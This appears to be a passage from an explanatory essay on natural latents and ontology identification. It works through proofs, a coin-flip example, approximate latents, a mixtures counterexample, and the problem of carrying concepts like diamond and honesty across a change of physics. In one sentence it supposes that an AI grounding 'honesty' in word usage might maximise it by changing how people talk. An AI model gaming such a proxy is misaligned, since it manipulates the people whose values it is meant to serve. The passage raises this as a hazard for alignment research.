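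To prove this, suppose Bob knows the value of his latent, but Alice's could still be "hot" or "cold". Bob could determine which from either part of the data. If he found "hot" from the first part, he would learn that the second part must also give "hot". But his latent satisfies mediation, so he can't learn anything new about the second part from the first. Alice's latent therefore can't vary once his is fixed. For the other direction, assume Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob could use that satisfies mediation. $X_1$ and $X_2$ each trivially satisfy it, so Alice's latent is a function of each, which is what redundancy requires.

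De Blanc introduced his problem with an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, defines temperature by the movement of atoms, and then learns quantum physics. For this agent, the theorem implies that any later theory that makes the same predictions about the two chunks, and explains why they agree, must have variables that determine the temperature. The theories can still disagree about other data, such as laboratory experiments. But the theorem proves only that a translation exists, and somebody still has to find it. It also can't distinguish Celsius from Fahrenheit or from the reversed digits of Section 1, since each is a function of the others.

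### A thousand flips of a coin

A coin with unknown probability $p$ of heads is flipped 1,000 times. Let $X_1$ be the first 500 flips and $X_2$ the other 500. The flips are independent given $p$, so $p$ satisfies mediation exactly.

Redundancy holds only approximately. If the coin is fair, the share of heads in 500 flips has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.022.$$

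For example, the first half might contain 251 heads and the second 243, which gives estimates of 0.502 and 0.486. Another agent might model the coin's shape and the way someone throws it, without ever thinking about $p$. If its variables explain why the two halves agree, they must determine $p$ at least roughly.

The redundancy condition measures uncertainty as entropy. After 500 flips of a nearly fair coin, about 3 bits of uncertainty remain about $p$ to the nearest percentage point, roughly as much as in a choice among nine equally likely values. Less uncertainty remains about a coarser latent. Wentworth and Lorell considered two batches of 1,000 flips, with every value of $p$ equally likely beforehand, and asked whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Given the second batch, an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty remains about the answer. Their theorem then guarantees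 that someone who knows $p$ has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

But the coarse latent fails the other condition, because it explains little of the agreement between the halves. The table gives approximate figures for the 1,000 flips, again assuming every value of $p$ is equally likely.

| Latent | Shared information it leaves unexplained | Information about it that one half lacks and the other would add |
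|---|---|---|
| The exact value of $p$ | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| The more common side in the first half | 2.5 bits | 0.08 bits, for the second half |
| No latent at all | 3.4 bits | 0 bits |

### Nearly natural and nearly agreed

Exact natural latents are rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of two people who see the same random bit, which is an exact natural latent. If a fresh coin toss replaces the second person's bit one time in a hundred, the two still share 0.955 bits of information, but there is nothing informative that both can work out with certainty. Practical uses therefore depend on how well approximate natural latents work.

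A related post, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), derives a rule that holds for any latent. If $M$ is the shared information that the latent leaves unexplained, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the amounts of information about it that each part lacks, then

$$R_1 + R_2 = I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2) + M.$$

For the exact value of $p$, the right-hand side is $4.4 - 3.4 + 0 = 1$ bit, or half a bit for each half. More flips don't reduce this, because the second half always doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds half a bit of information about $p$, whether each half has 500 flips or 500,000. But the error becomes smaller relative to the shared information, which keeps growing. For two almost identical measurements with normally distributed noise, the best compromise still leaves both kinds of error at about a fifth of a bit.

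The assumption of shared predictions is a bigger problem. Wentworth and Lorell themselves published a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In it, a channel carries messages of a million bits. The output copies the input if the channel works and is random if it is broken. Alice assigns a probability of $2^{-50}$ to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to its working. For Alice, the message is a nearly perfect natural latent between input and output. For Bob, the input and output share almost no information, so an empty latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit. By a standard measure, their predictions are about 50 bits apart, but their latents differ by a million bits.

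One can object that Alice and Bob hardly agree at all, since each is practically certain of what the other considers impossible. One commenter also thought the result was as it should be, because a single decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up their subject. That may be right, but it doesn't help the diamond-making AI, for which the discovery of nuclei was such an experiment. The 2024 post offers a partial repair. If the latent is constructed in a particular way, the two agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the data, though the general guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows.

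### Diamonds, chairs and honesty

To apply the theorem to diamonds, someone has to choose the two parts, and both obvious choices have a problem.

The parts could be two camera images. The old and new physics may well make the same predictions about images, but a natural latent must be recoverable from each image alone, and a perfect fake looks the same as a diamond in all of them. The same problem arises for the friend who vanished. *The Pointers Problem* stressed that people care about facts that their observations don't determine, and redundancy excludes those facts if the parts are observations.

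The parts could instead be the left and right halves of the crystal. Either half is enough to determine that the crystal is diamond, whether or not anyone looks. But the theorem requires both models to give the same probabilities to the state of each half, and one model describes that state in terms of atoms while the other uses nuclei and electrons. The models need a common description of the halves before the theorem applies, and finding one is a large part of the original problem.

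A middle course seems the most promising. Both theories can describe a crystal's density, its hardness and how it bends light, and they can give the same values for these even if they differ on what matter consists of. A concept that can be inferred from such measurements on either half of the crystal should survive the change. But the crystal's share of carbon-14 can also be inferred from either half, so the new model will be able to represent both "diamond" and "diamond without carbon-14", and the theorem can't determine which of them the AI should make.

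Many of the things people value seem less like diamond than like the question about chimpanzees. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) complains that work on natural latents keeps using gases, dogs and biased coins as examples, and rarely deals with friendship, loyalty or goodness. One reader suggested testing "honesty". A person who sets an ant trap deceives the ants, but few people would call this dishonest. An ambush in war also deceives, yet it seems much less dishonest than waving a white flag to lure the enemy closer. Whether something counts as dishonest seems to depend on who is communicating with whom, and partly on whether we approve. Another reader had doubts even about "chair". Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, and that similarity matters less to a mind that never sits.

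A defender could choose different parts, such as the ways two groups of people use the word "honest". Any model that explained why the groups agree would have to contain what their usage has in common. But this would be a variable for what people call honest, and an AI might maximise it by changing how people talk.

Critics also disagree about which failure to expect. According to *A Test Suite for Concepts*, Yudkowsky worries that an AI might share no reflective concepts with people, while Charlie Steiner worries that there will be too many candidates for what people value.

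### Evidence from trained networks

The evidence that trained networks use natural latents is indirect. Wentworth and Lorell point to the readable features found in networks, the success of merging different networks, and signs that networks converge, though these signs are weaker than they first appeared (see Section 7). They also argue that because a baby can learn a word from a handful of examples, she must have narrowed down the possible meanings before she hears it. Natural latents would explain all of this, but so might similar training data, similar network designs and, for babies, similar brains.

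They give a reason to expect natural latents. Any latent that satisfies mediation contains at least as much information as a natural one, so a system that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel would do well to keep only the natural latent. But they report no measurements of mediation or redundancy inside a trained network. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* suggests a different test. As two views of an object overlap less, the concept they share should lose its features one at a time instead of gradually blurring, and researchers could look for this in networks.

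A more direct test would use an old network, its replacement, and pictures cut into halves. Redundancy is fairly easy to check: one can train a probe to read a variable of the old network from each half alone. Mediation is harder, because the two halves also share their lighting, their camera and much of the scene, and hardly any single concept could account for all of that. But the proof that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's requires only that hers satisfy redundancy and his satisfy mediation. The old network's variable therefore doesn't have to account for everything the halves share, as long as the new network's variables together do.
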